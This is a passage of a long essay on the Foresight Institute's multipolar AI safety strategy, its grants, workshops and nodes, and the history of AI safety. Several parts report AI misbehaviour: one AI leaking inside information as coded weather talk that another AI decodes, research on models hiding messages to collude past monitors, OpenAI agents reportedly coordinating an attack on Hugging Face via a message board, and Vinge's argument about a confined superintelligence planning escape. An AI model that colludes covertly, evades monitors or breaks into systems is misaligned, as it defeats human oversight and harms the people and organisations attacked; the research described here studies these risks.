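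Smart contracts, the subject of Szabo's session in 2000, are programs that carry out an agreement when its conditions are met. Alice's software might release her half of a project as soon as Bob's half arrives, and Bob could read the code beforehand to check that it will. But when a contract pays for a delivery, the parties still have to trust whoever reports that the goods have arrived, which programmers call the oracle problem.

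Computation on encrypted data lets someone process information without seeing it. Suppose Alice wants Bob to add 40 and 50 without learning either number. She adds a secret 7 to the first and a secret 12 to the second, and sends him 47 and 62. Bob returns 109, and Alice subtracts 19 to get 90. Homomorphic encryption uses much harder mathematics to do the same for more complicated calculations. A hospital could use it to train a company's AI model on patient records without seeing the model or handing over the records. Duettmann and colleagues admit that this still takes far too much computing power to do on a large scale.

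Mutual inspection is the most ambitious tool. Duettmann and colleagues took the term "active shield" from *Engines*, but they want several powers to run the shield together. Each part would look for dangerous uses of technology and watch the other parts, and if one part went rogue, the rest would combine against it. The monitors would work like a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about a bag. But if a monitor keeps its data secret, the other parts can't easily check whether it is leaking that data.

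The chapter's own example shows that good technology isn't enough. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, worked on ThinThread, a surveillance system that would have decrypted a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections.

Sobel and Grimmelmann, in *No Mods, No Masters*, make a related criticism of the hope that fixed rules in software can free online communities from human control. They call it a "mirage" because most content moderation comes from within the communities that use it. An active shield would have the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which experiments count as dangerous and update the list when a new technology appears.

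### Why not one good ruler?

In a 2006 article, Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. He thought a singleton could end arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off, but that a bad one might be very hard to remove.

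He strengthened the case for global control in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), where he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If each of a thousand laboratories has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent and the risk over a century is about 63 per cent. A balance of power does not lower these figures unless somebody also monitors the laboratories.

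Duettmann and colleagues accept most of this, which is why they propose the shield. A shield that worked everywhere might even count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, because nobody could successfully defy its rules. They admit a "great fear" that the shield would amount to a permanent military takeover. So they disagree with Bostrom more about who should control common enforcement than about whether the world needs it. Dividing control makes it possible to correct a corrupt part, but the parts may fail to agree in an emergency.

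Another plan is to align one leading AI, or give it goals that are good for people, and let it protect the world from badly designed rivals. Duettmann and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify such goals, since people have never agreed on what is valuable. Goals can also change as minds develop. Parents evolved to care for their children because this passed on their genes, but they now love their children for their own sake. If a dominant AI's goals were slightly wrong, nobody could correct it.

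Duettmann adds in *Direct help with AI info and computer security* that an aligned AI isn't safe if attackers can steal it. Attackers would have the most reason to steal the leading system.

The chapter on AI goes further and claims that as long as AI systems pursue their goals by consent in a multipolar world, "we need not worry about their goal structure". This is too strong because it makes safety depend entirely on security, and an AI whose goals lead it to try to get past its limits will keep looking for a gap. Research on goals would still help in a multipolar world by reducing the number of systems that try to get past their limits.

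### When would two powers cooperate?

The two approaches differ most on what a leading project's rivals will do. In the invented example below, powers A and B each choose to trade or attack, and higher numbers are better.

| Choices | Both well defended | Only B is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Both trade | A 6, B 6 | A 6, B 6 |
| A attacks, B trades | A 1, B 3 | A 9, B −10 |
| A trades, B attacks | A 3, B 1 | A 3, B 1 |
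| Both attack | A 0, B 0 | A 4, B −5 |

If both are well defended, each does better by trading, whatever the other does, so they trade and get 6 each. They don't need to like each other or want the same things.

If only B is vulnerable, A does better by attacking, whatever B does. B can work this out, and since it would lose 10 points by waiting but only 5 by fighting, it attacks too. A ends up with 4 and B with −5. Even A, the stronger power, gets 2 points less than it would from trading, because B can't trust it not to attack.

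A would therefore gain by helping B repair its defences. The chapter on physical threats mentions a real case in which the United States offered other nuclear powers its inventions for preventing rogue launches. But if A could take 9 points even when B fought back, it would have no selfish reason to help.

This can happen even if B has some defences. If A attacks while B trades, and the attack has probability *p* of succeeding, A gets an average of 9*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 8*p*. That is more than the 6 A would get from trade if *p* is above 62.5 per cent. If trade were worth 8 to each side, *p* would have to be above 87.5 per cent. Drexler's Paretotopian argument also depends on larger gains from trade making attack less attractive, and the book credits Miller and Drexler with working out its key ideas together.

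A government that believes a rival will soon have a world-dominating AI is in B's position. Duettmann and colleagues point out that it may attack on that belief alone, even if such an AI is impossible. This is a good reason not to announce a plan for one project to take charge of the world. The same danger applies to the active shield, because whoever deployed one first could use it against everyone else. Duettmann and colleagues write that they have "no simple answer to this problem".

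### Would competition make AI less safe?

Rival developers have a reason to hurry. A company that tests its model for six months may lose customers to one that tests for two, while a developer with no rivals could take as long as it wanted. Duettmann and colleagues reply that people should separate competition to build better AI from the use of AI for violence, and that if nobody can attack anyone else, competition mainly produces better services. This partly addresses the danger of war, but a careless developer can still cause a disaster without attacking anyone.

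Duettmann and colleagues also praise the US Constitution for accepting slower government in return for fewer serious abuses, writing that "friction is a feature, not a bug". But customers pay for speed, so markets tend to remove friction. In the chapter on AI, their remedy is for the interested parties to agree on standards and for evaluators to check models against them without seeing how the models work inside. Unless somebody can compel developers to take part, the most reckless can stay out, which is the same weakness the Foresight Guidelines have.

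Attack may also be cheaper than defence. A burglar has to visit every house, but once malicious software works, attacking another computer costs almost nothing. If finding a flaw costs a million dollars and a million computers have it, the attacker pays a dollar per computer. Doubling the cost of finding flaws would raise that to only two dollars. Defenders therefore need software without the flaw, or a design that limits the damage each flaw can do.

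*Uphold Voluntarism* is more optimistic about computer security than physical security, because any physical wall can be broken but a software boundary can be close to perfect. This difference supports using verified software, but it helps little against an engineered virus, for which the book relies on monitoring.

Getting companies to use secure systems is also difficult. Small companies can skip expensive security while criminals concentrate on bigger targets, and by the time these companies are big, they can afford to manage the damage. The chapter expresses hope for a "genetic takeover", in which secure systems grow alongside the old ones until they can replace them, as personal computers did with many mainframes.

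They think blockchains could be where this starts, because insecure ones quickly lose their users' money. But in February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit without breaking the underlying blockchain. They tampered with the web page that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers.

### Could AI systems leave people out?

Even if AI systems don't attack people, they may prefer to deal with one another. *Welcome New Players* describes an experiment in which an AI had inside information about Microsoft that it wasn't supposed to reveal. When asked about the company's shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers saw only a comment on the weather, but a second AI worked out the bad news and changed its investment advice.

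AI systems might also make more reliable promises than people can, because two programs could read each other's code and prove how the other will act. Duettmann and colleagues want people to use such programs as representatives that would find partners and bargain for them. A representative could give its owner access to deals between machines, but the owner would have to trust it, and might not understand what it had agreed to.

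The book also addresses the concern that people may have little to offer AI systems. It appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or draw 20 plans in an hour, and a person can write one report or draw one plan. The AI gives up five reports for each plan it draws, while the person gives up only one. If the person draws plans and trades each to the AI for three reports, both gain.

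But the principle does not guarantee a living wage. If the AI draws 20 plans an hour and anyone can rent it for 50 cents an hour, each plan costs 2.5 cents, so a person who draws one plan an hour can't earn more than 2.5 cents an hour.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that better institutions alone won't be stable under these conditions, because governments and companies that no longer need people's work have less reason to look after them. They want to spread technology that keeps people economically useful. Duettmann and colleagues similarly hope that AI, biotechnology and brain technology will strengthen people's position. The outlook from the uploading exercise at Foresight's weekend in May 2000 had been much less hopeful about this.

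People could instead live on what they own, if AI systems and their owners respected human property rights. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* argues that agreements between major powers to share resources could make the future more varied than rule by one power, but would need much stronger enforcement than exists now. Human property rights would need stronger enforcement too, because people could no longer bargain by withholding their labour.

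### Buterin's version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has a similar philosophy, which he calls "d/acc", short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (*d/acc*, 2025). He wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves and that spread power, such as better vaccines and secure software. Bostrom's differential technological development also favours protective technologies, but it does not require them to spread power.

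Duettmann (2024) writes in the simplified LessWrong edition of *Gaming the Future* that the book explores many of the d/acc movement's themes in depth and gives context for Foresight's AI grants. Buterin is more willing to plan for an emergency brake, and in the same essay he considers a mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if superintelligence looked imminent. Several international bodies would have to keep approving the use of the most powerful chips, and they could switch off either all of the chips or none. This would stop any one body from using the brake against its rivals, but together the bodies would hold a great deal of central power.

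### What came out of the workshops?

Foresight turned the book's questions into a series of workshops and held the 2023 meeting at the Internet Archive in San Francisco. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation* (Foresight Institute, 2023) lists questions based on the book, such as how cryptography could help people cooperate and defend civilisation. The report, *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Foresight Institute, 2023), also covers Foresight's AI safety grants, including those for work on copying brains into software and on games between many AI systems.

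By the following year the agenda was closer to ordinary AI policy. The Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024) is the report of a workshop on cryptography, security and multipolar scenarios, held on 14 and 15 May 2024. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Intelligent Cooperation Workshop 2024* (2024) has recordings from its working groups. One group worked on helping cyber defenders more than attackers, which fits the book well. Others worked on international standards for testing AI and on coordination between countries, which would probably need government support.

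Foresight also made an interactive map of the field, the Secure Multipolar AI Tech Tree. *Foresight Tech Trees* lists the map's five goals, which include private collaboration between AI systems and AI that outsiders can verify. For each goal, the map shows technical obstacles, possible solutions and who is working on them. It can help funders find neglected work, but it can't show that the solutions will be secure when combined.

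On 5 July 2026 Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) held a workshop in Seoul on how AI could strengthen democracy. CAIF's *'Supercooperation'* (2026) describes Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that uses citizens' conversations with an AI chatbot to develop laws. The subject fits the book's interest in cooperation, but making law through parliament is very different from cooperating without a ruler.

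These meetings mostly produced reports, recorded talks and lists of research problems. They brought cryptographers and AI safety researchers together, but they did not test the central claim that a group of secured AI systems would keep one another in check.

### What do the cyber gains of 2026 change?

*Uphold Voluntarism* warns that a world safe from AI must first be safe from cyberwar. It argues that civilisation had escaped a coordinated attack on many systems at once partly because human attackers had to find each flaw and write the software to exploit it. It also argues that machines could already take over this work, citing a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which a winning system found and exploited unknown flaws by itself. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI's agents organised among themselves, suggests that the shortage of human attackers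 now offers less protection.

Defenders can use the same skills. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "computer security"* points out that AI systems are getting better at both finding flaws and patching them. They might also reduce the work of verifying software. The original seL4 proof took roughly twenty person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, verifying a large modern operating system of about thirty million lines would take nearly 70,000 person-years. People will never do that by hand, but AI systems that write proofs might verify the most important parts.

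Foresight's plan depends on replacing old software before attacks become too damaging. This is difficult because an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while hospitals and power companies may take years to replace their software. The plan predicted that companies would keep patching insecure systems until a disaster. In the payoff table, a country that is slow to replace its software is in B's position.

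Developers deciding who can use the new models also have to choose between the two dangers Foresight wants to avoid. If everyone gets a model that can break into most computers, a small group can do enormous damage. If the developer limits the model to a small group of testers, the company and its chosen partners have a power that others lack. A d/acc supporter would probably give the tools to defenders first, but the company would still decide who counts as a defender.

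## What does Foresight fund and run in AI safety now?

Foresight gives grants to AI safety researchers, holds workshops and runs shared offices in San Francisco and Berlin. According to Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026), its AI safety programme cost about $1.5 million in 2024, two-fifths of the institute's total spending. In 2018 the whole institute spent less than half a million dollars, according to tax data in Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*. Its AI safety work then centred on a yearly meeting.

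### Meetings about an AI race

The first of these meetings took place in San Francisco on 10 August 2017, with 22 participants, including people from OpenAI, Google Brain, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Duettmann (2017) reported in *Artificial General Intelligence* that their estimates of when such AI would arrive ranged from 0 to 80 years. The estimates of 0 came from people who counted civilisation as a superintelligence already, or who set a very low bar for what qualified. Many participants saw a substantial chance that it would arrive within 25 years, and the group took seriously the possibility that it would take only 5 to 10 years, arriving between 2022 and 2027.

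Some of the strategies they discussed contradicted one another. One was to build general AI sooner, because the world is in danger for as long as anyone might deploy a dangerous system. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, it adds up to about 18 per cent over twenty years. A limited AI that could end the danger would then be worth deploying if deploying it had less than an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. That threshold applies only if the deployment would end the danger. An AI able to stop every hostile project would also be close to the single dominant power that Foresight's leaders argue against.

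About fifty people took part in the 2018 meeting, some remotely. They included the donor Jaan Tallinn and Carl Shulman, the former AI-box gatekeeper. Participants discussed how governments and companies could avoid a race in which everyone cuts corners on safety. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020) recommended that rivals start by cooperating on concrete, low-stakes issues to set precedents for when the stakes were higher. They also wanted a community of experts and decision-makers who trusted one another enough to coordinate quickly. For security, they recommended wider use of the verified software seL4.

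One of the more unusual proposals from the third meeting, on 20 June 2019, was "proof of training". *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, 2019) describes a session on it led by Pindar Wong of the Hong Kong Smart Contracts Initiative. AI chips would generate tokens as developers trained models in an agreed, well-documented way. A sudden jump in tokens would warn other countries that somebody was pulling ahead, and they could try to de-escalate. But a developer who wanted to pull ahead secretly would have a reason to use chips that generated no tokens.

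Another session recommended building least privilege into systems from the start. Miller, who was there, held the same position. Many of the other next steps were further research or new partnerships.

Foresight Institute's *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope* (2018), a fundraising letter, reports that participants rated the meetings "one of the top events on AI Safety in the world". Guests tend to be polite, and fundraising letters quote the most favorable comments. The participant lists are better evidence, because they show that Foresight could still bring rival laboratories together. To show that the meetings also had influence, someone would have to find a laboratory or government that acted on one of the proposals.

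Foresight then shifted its workshops to bringing computer security experts and AI safety researchers together. It later wrote that it did this because a lot of other governance work had appeared by then.

### Could copying a brain make AI safer?

In 2023 Foresight returned to an older interest, whole brain emulation, with a two-day workshop that Anders Sandberg chaired in Oxford. *EA relevant Foresight Institute workshops in 2023* announced it for 22–23 May. Sandberg had co-written a technical roadmap for emulation in 2008. In the workshop report, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the organisers said that, to the best of their understanding, nobody had assessed the field comprehensively since then.

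The case for emulation is that software copied from a human brain would be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". The copy would start with the values of the person scanned, so researchers would not have to write down human values or train a network to have them. If such minds existed before general AI, they might help people control it. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* describes this as changing the order in which technologies arrive, which is Bostrom's idea of differential technological development.

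The word "simply" is an overstatement. People's values differ, and some people behave badly when they gain power. A copy that could run thousands of times faster than its original and make more copies of itself would have a great deal of power. It would probably still be easier to understand than an entirely new kind of mind, because people have long experience of judging one another.

The organisers knew of a more practical danger, that the neuroscience needed for brain emulation might speed up general AI without making it safer. The description of Zanichelli's talk, *What can AI do for Whole Brain Emulation*, mentions this concern. Scientists have to learn a lot about how brains compute before they can emulate one, and AI developers could use some of that knowledge long before scientists had enough for an emulation.

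They also worried that emulation might come too late. Sandberg called his talk "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, Or too Little, Too Late?", and the workshop aimed partly to find out whether emulation could be developed faster. The text of the uploading exercise at Foresight's weekend in May 2000 had already argued that AI would come first. In May 2024, according to Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI*, sixty experts met in Berkeley to continue the discussion and extend it to brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine.

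One proposed shortcut is a "lo-fi" emulation, in which researchers would train a network on recordings of a person's behaviour and brain activity instead of copying the brain cell by cell. This might be possible much sooner, but most of the original argument no longer applies, because a trained network can match a person in every recorded situation and still behave differently in a new one.

### Announced budgets and money paid

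Foresight launched its AI safety grants in August 2023 for neurotechnology, computer security and safe interaction among many AI systems. It later added the use of AI to automate research and forecasting. The advertised budget has gone up and then down:

| Announced | Yearly budget | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1–1.2 million | Three |
| November 2024 | $1.5–2 million | Four |
| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | The same four |
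| By June 2026 | About $3 million | Seven, including longevity and nanotechnology |

Foresight's spending is easiest to establish for 2024. Siviq records $1,468,345 in grants that year, for all subjects. The audited accounts list $1,521,588 for the AI safety programme, which may include costs other than grants. The two figures are close, so most of the grant money probably went to AI safety, but the grant total also includes $30,000 in general-purpose gifts, of which $10,000 went to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The advertised budget for most of 2024 was $1–1.2 million, so Foresight seems to have spent somewhat more than it had promised.

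The 2025 budget of $5 million was a much bigger promise, and more than the $3.7 million the whole institute had spent in 2024. A large gift of cryptocurrency had helped, but at the end of 2024 Foresight held only $1.4 million reserved for AI safety, plus a $2 million endowment for whole brain emulation. It would have had to raise much more to pay out the full budget, and the 2024 accounts don't show whether it did. The lower figure for 2026 suggests that Foresight couldn't keep up that rate, or didn't want to.

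Even the larger sum is small for the field. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months, roughly 26 times what Foresight's programme cost in all of 2024.

### What have grantees produced?

The largest American grants of 2024 included $145,419 to Empiriqal, $107,110 to FAR AI, which researches AI safety, and $100,000 to the University of Pennsylvania. MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, received $70,000. Foresight's list of grantees gives names and institutions but doesn't link each grant to a publication, so some of the work below may have had other funding.

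The brain emulation report is the clearest case, because Foresight Institute's *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* states that Foresight funded it. Niccolò Zanichelli, who had spoken at the Oxford workshop, wrote it with Maximilian Schons and three others. To assess how far science is from emulating a human brain, they reviewed progress in recording brain activity, mapping the connections between neurons and simulating brains, in animals from worms to humans. Scientists mapped the wiring of a worm with about 300 neurons in 1986 but still can't reproduce the animal faithfully in software. Philip Shiu, a co-author, had led a 2024 simulation of a fruit fly's brain that correctly predicted much of its response to tastes. A fly has about 140,000 neurons, and a person has some 600,000 times as many.

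Christian Schroeder de Witt, an Oxford researcher on the grantee list, studies whether AI systems can conspire. For a 2024 paper on secret collusion, he and his colleagues tested several language models on the separate skills needed to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Most did poorly, but GPT-4 was clearly better than its predecessors, so the researchers recommended continued monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did not need to hide messages this way because they had found a message board they could use to communicate.

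Benjamin Wilson, of the forecasting website Metaculus, works on automated forecasting. In a spring 2025 tournament, AI systems working without human help and professional forecasters answered the same questions about future events. The professionals won clearly. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the result may already be out of date.

In computer security, the grantees include Florian Tramèr, one of CaMeL's designers, and Gernot Heiser, who leads the work on seL4. Aurélien Nicolas has a newer project, Inversed, on cryptographic identity for AI agents. It is meant to let an agent that receives data from another agent check who sent the data and who is accountable for it.

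Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Gaming the Future*, is also on the list. He co-founded Agoric with Dean Tribble, a Foresight director. Such connections are common in small fields, and Foresight requires applicants to disclose theirs. It reported no grants to related persons in its 2024 tax filing. Still, a grant to Miller is weak evidence that Foresight's ideas have found support outside its circle.

### The nodes

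The Foresight Institute opened its Berlin and San Francisco "nodes" on 1 April 2026, according to *A Node Manager's Diary* by Royes, who manages the Berlin node. Each offers grants, free office space and computing power to people who use AI for science or safety. The institute lists 267 attendees for the San Francisco launch party in *Foresight's San Francisco AI Node*.

Royes's diary of the first two months in Berlin describes residents working together one day a week and discussing their projects after lunch. The node also held talks on trustworthy AI agents, a masterclass on privacy and a twelve-hour workshop on building agents for research. AI Safety Berlin, a local group, settled in next door and was about to have nine desks. Royes gives an example of the node's "micro-magic" in which two visiting researchers stayed for lunch because there were spare sandwiches and ended up discussing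 whether to bring a brain-imaging device to the July workshop.

That workshop, on secure and independent AI, was planned for 18–19 July, and Foresight has since published a talk from it. So people are using the nodes, but most of the output so far is events. Six months is too short to judge the research. A fair test would be whether residents go on to do work they could not have done with a grant alone.

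Tying grants to the offices makes them harder to get for researchers who can't relocate. Foresight now strongly prefers applicants who will work at a node, and in June 2026 it accepted requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. In 2024 about two-fifths of its grant money went to recipients outside the United States. Some of them could presumably move to Berlin, but a university laboratory with its own equipment can't easily move.

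Foresight has also gained a partner node in Cape Town, run with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. The autumn 2026 call, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, offers typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000 under three headings:

- computing hardware that individuals or communities own themselves
- coordination and accountability, including insurance against harm from AI
- AI-driven biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology

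Computer security was the first area on the June list, but it no longer has its own heading. That is surprising because AI agents broke into Hugging Face over the summer and Foresight's wider plan depends on secure software. The Foresight Institute explains that other areas also matter and that it chose ones it considers largely neglected. Security may now be attracting more money from other funders.

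### The case for neglected work

Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) gives the same reason for the earlier grants. Many funders were trying to align AI systems, so Foresight would support human abilities, automated research and secure cooperation, and it excluded general alignment research. The institute also considers what its community can contribute, which helps explain why cryptographers and neuroscientists do well at getting grants.

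This makes sense for a small funder because an extra $100,000 increases the budget of a $1 million field by 10 per cent and that of a $100 million field by 0.1 per cent. But this is a reason to fund the small field only if work in it can reduce the risk at all.

Emulation is the hardest of Foresight's choices to defend on these grounds. In its 2025 call, Foresight asked for meaningful progress within one to three years because general AI might come soon. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about five-hundredfold in three years. Scientists seem unlikely to get from emulating a fly's brain to emulating a person's in that time. Duettmann's report on the 2017 meeting had concluded that extra effort should go to work that would matter if general AI came early, especially if the same work would also help later.

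One decent reply is that AI may speed up neuroscience too, which is why Foresight now gives priority to projects that use AI as their main tool. Another is that emulation would have more time if governments or companies slowed AI down. Both are possible, but the first development would also speed up the AI that emulation is supposed to arrive before. Brain research that could be useful sooner, such as using neuroscience methods to examine what happens inside a trained network, seems a better fit for the deadlines in Foresight's call.

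Outside ratings don't help much in judging whether a grant made AI safer. Charity Navigator's *The Foresight Institute*, for example, gives the institute 100 per cent for listing its website on its tax form. Grantees have to report their progress to Foresight, and an independent reviewer could compare those reports with the original proposals and with what rejected applicants achieved without a grant.

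### Who leads Foresight, and how much nanotechnology is left?

Christine Peterson is interim president, forty years after she co-founded the institute. Allison Duettmann was president and chief executive until October 2026 and remains on the board, according to Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann*.

Nanotechnology is now more prominent in Foresight's descriptions of its work than in its itemised spending. Around the time of the Oxford workshop, Foresight explained how it chose its subjects and said that most of its fellowships, prizes, workshops and seminars still concerned molecular nanotechnology. The 2024 accounts also list molecular machines first among its subjects, but they record only $32,520 for awards of all kinds, against $1.5 million for AI safety. Donors had reserved about $422,000 for the Feynman Prizes and more than eight times as much for AI safety and brain emulation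 together. These figures somewhat understate the nanotechnology work, because the accounts do not divide the $611,000 spent on events by subject, and Foresight held a workshop on designing nanomachines that October.

By 2026 Foresight was treating nanotechnology partly as an application of AI. The June version of its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered smaller grants for nanotechnology than for AI safety, and did not require the nanotechnology projects to reduce the risks from AI. Applicants were to use AI to design, simulate or build molecular machines. Ben Goertzel had worked on a similar proposal with the chemist Chris Schafmeister at a Foresight workshop in 2018.

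## Would AI safety have arisen without the nanotechnology circle?

AI safety would probably have arisen without Foresight's circle, though later and with different leaders. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good wrote about machines beyond human control more than twenty years before Foresight existed, and recent progress in deep learning would have worried some researchers anyway. But the early writings led to no organisation for decades, and when Yudkowsky helped found one in 2000, he was already taking part in Foresight's discussions.

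The answer also depends on what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple view that the field includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On that view, the field hardly needed the nanotechnology circle. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces it partly to safety engineering and the ethics of technology, and keeping a self-driving car from hitting cyclists doesn't require a theory of superintelligence. The question is harder to answer for the narrower field that studies whether AI could escape human control and threaten human survival.

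### Wiener, Good and Vinge

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in a 1960 essay that people could lose control of machines. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his warning that the "dominance of the machine" comes nearer as machines become more efficient and work at a higher psychological level. He also argued that if people can't interrupt a machine once it has started, they should be sure its purpose is what they really want. This is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem.

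Good based his "intelligence explosion" on what he called an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. According to a note by Good, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, his paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, when Drexler was seven.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky's early plans also combined hurry with concern about control, but Good gave control only a clause.

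The basic fear is older still. Burden and colleagues (2023) find it in *Frankenstein*, Samuel Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines" and Asimov's robot stories, though they call most thinking about human-level AI before 2000 extremely speculative. These stories help to explain why people understood the warning when they heard it, but not why anyone made a career of AI safety.

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge presented Good's idea more as a warning. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge quoted Good's definition and complained that Good had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after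 2030.

Vinge named Drexler mainly to disagree with him. Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. An hour for the masters would give the prisoner about 114 years to plan an escape. He also rejected building strict rules into the machine, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, and competition would favour more dangerous machines without them.

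So Vinge took the idea of a runaway from Good and argued against Drexler on confinement. His essay may also have influenced the Foresight circle. In it he wrote that people still had "the freedom to establish initial conditions" for the Singularity. Seven years later, the organisers of Foresight's "Confronting Singularity" weekend gave the same reason for holding it, in almost the same words.

### What the Extropians argued about in 1998

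In September 1998 Robin Hanson tried to get the Extropians' email list to examine Vinge's claims one by one. Much of the argument in the posts, collected as Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), is about speed. Vinge thought faster processors would bring much faster progress. Hanson objected that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that a century of faster computing had barely changed economic growth. The world economy was then doubling about every two decades. Even if computers came to dominate it, Hanson expected it to double perhaps every two years, and he doubted that this was as fast as Vinge meant.

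Hal Finney, a programmer, questioned the claim that people could predict nothing about superhuman minds. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it avoids them by treating them as large animals. People might likewise predict a few simple things about a superintelligence. AI safety research depends on something like this claim, because nobody can prepare for a mind if they can predict nothing about it.

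Vinge had ranked a very sudden takeoff as the most likely future and no Singularity as the second most likely. He would not defend his opinions about timing in detail, and Hanson eventually gave up asking him to. Hanson compared him with Drexler, who he said had dramatic private opinions about how soon nanotechnology would come but had not, as far as Hanson knew, defended them in public.

Nanotechnology was part of this debate from the start. One participant, John Clark, listed it as a separate path to the Singularity, and Hanson put off answering what he called Bostrom's "nanotech/upload analysis". The Extropians were therefore not independent of Drexler's ideas. But Foresight did not run their list, and Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson could all have met there even if Foresight had never held a gathering.

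The absence of the institute would thus have changed less than the absence of *Engines of Creation*. The Singularity Institute would have lost some deadlines, an audience and a place to seek funding if Foresight's gatherings had not existed. Its co-founder Atkins thought Foresight was too attached to nanotechnology anyway. Without the book, Yudkowsky would have lost one of his main reasons for hurrying, the fear that nanotechnology would destroy the planet first, and Bostrom would have lost the danger he listed first in 2002.

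### Researchers, donors and deep learning

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is the best example of an academic who came to AI safety from outside the nanotechnology circle. In their 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, he and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. The third edition, fifteen years later, cited Yudkowsky on Friendly AI. Russell's interest therefore seems to have begun independently, with contact with the circle's ideas coming later.

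The organisations that made the subject respectable are harder to separate from Foresight's successors. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists several of them. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. In April 2014 Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, published a widely noticed article on the dangers of AI, and the Future of Life Institute opened the next month. Elon Musk later gave the institute $10 million for research. Tallinn, already a donor to the Singularity Institute, helped found both organisations.

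*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) goes on to describe a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 and the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which several thousand AI researchers signed. Presumably few of those researchers had any connection with nanotechnology. But the Puerto Rico conference came six months after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, so its participants already had his book to draw on.

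*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and credits a 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", with turning their concerns into a technical programme. Machine-learning engineers would have run into some of the 2016 paper's five problems without reading Bostrom or Yudkowsky. For example, a system trained on sunny roads may fail in snow, and OpenAI's boat-racing program scored points without finishing its race. Deep learning made such failures common, and a field would probably have formed to study them. It is less clear that this field would have connected them with human extinction.

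Much of the money for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways of doing good. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety research at $336 million. Holden Karnofsky, who had doubted the Singularity Institute's team in 2011, later led Open Philanthropy. The movement's members took their arguments about AI risk largely from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so they did not reach the subject independently, but the movement did bring in donors who had no interest in assemblers.

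Deep learning best explains the timing. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent its methods, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought general AI was decades away until recent systems changed his mind. Neither he nor Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, came from the transhumanist mailing lists, but both signed a statement that month that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

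### How scholars trace the descent

Scholars differ widely in how much importance they give Foresight, depending on their subject. Patrick McCray's *The Visioneers* (2013) gives it the most. McCray, a historian of technology, used archives and interviews to follow Drexler and the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who promoted space settlements. He treats Foresight as one cause of the public excitement about nanotechnology. His book is not about AI safety, which was still a tiny field in 2013.

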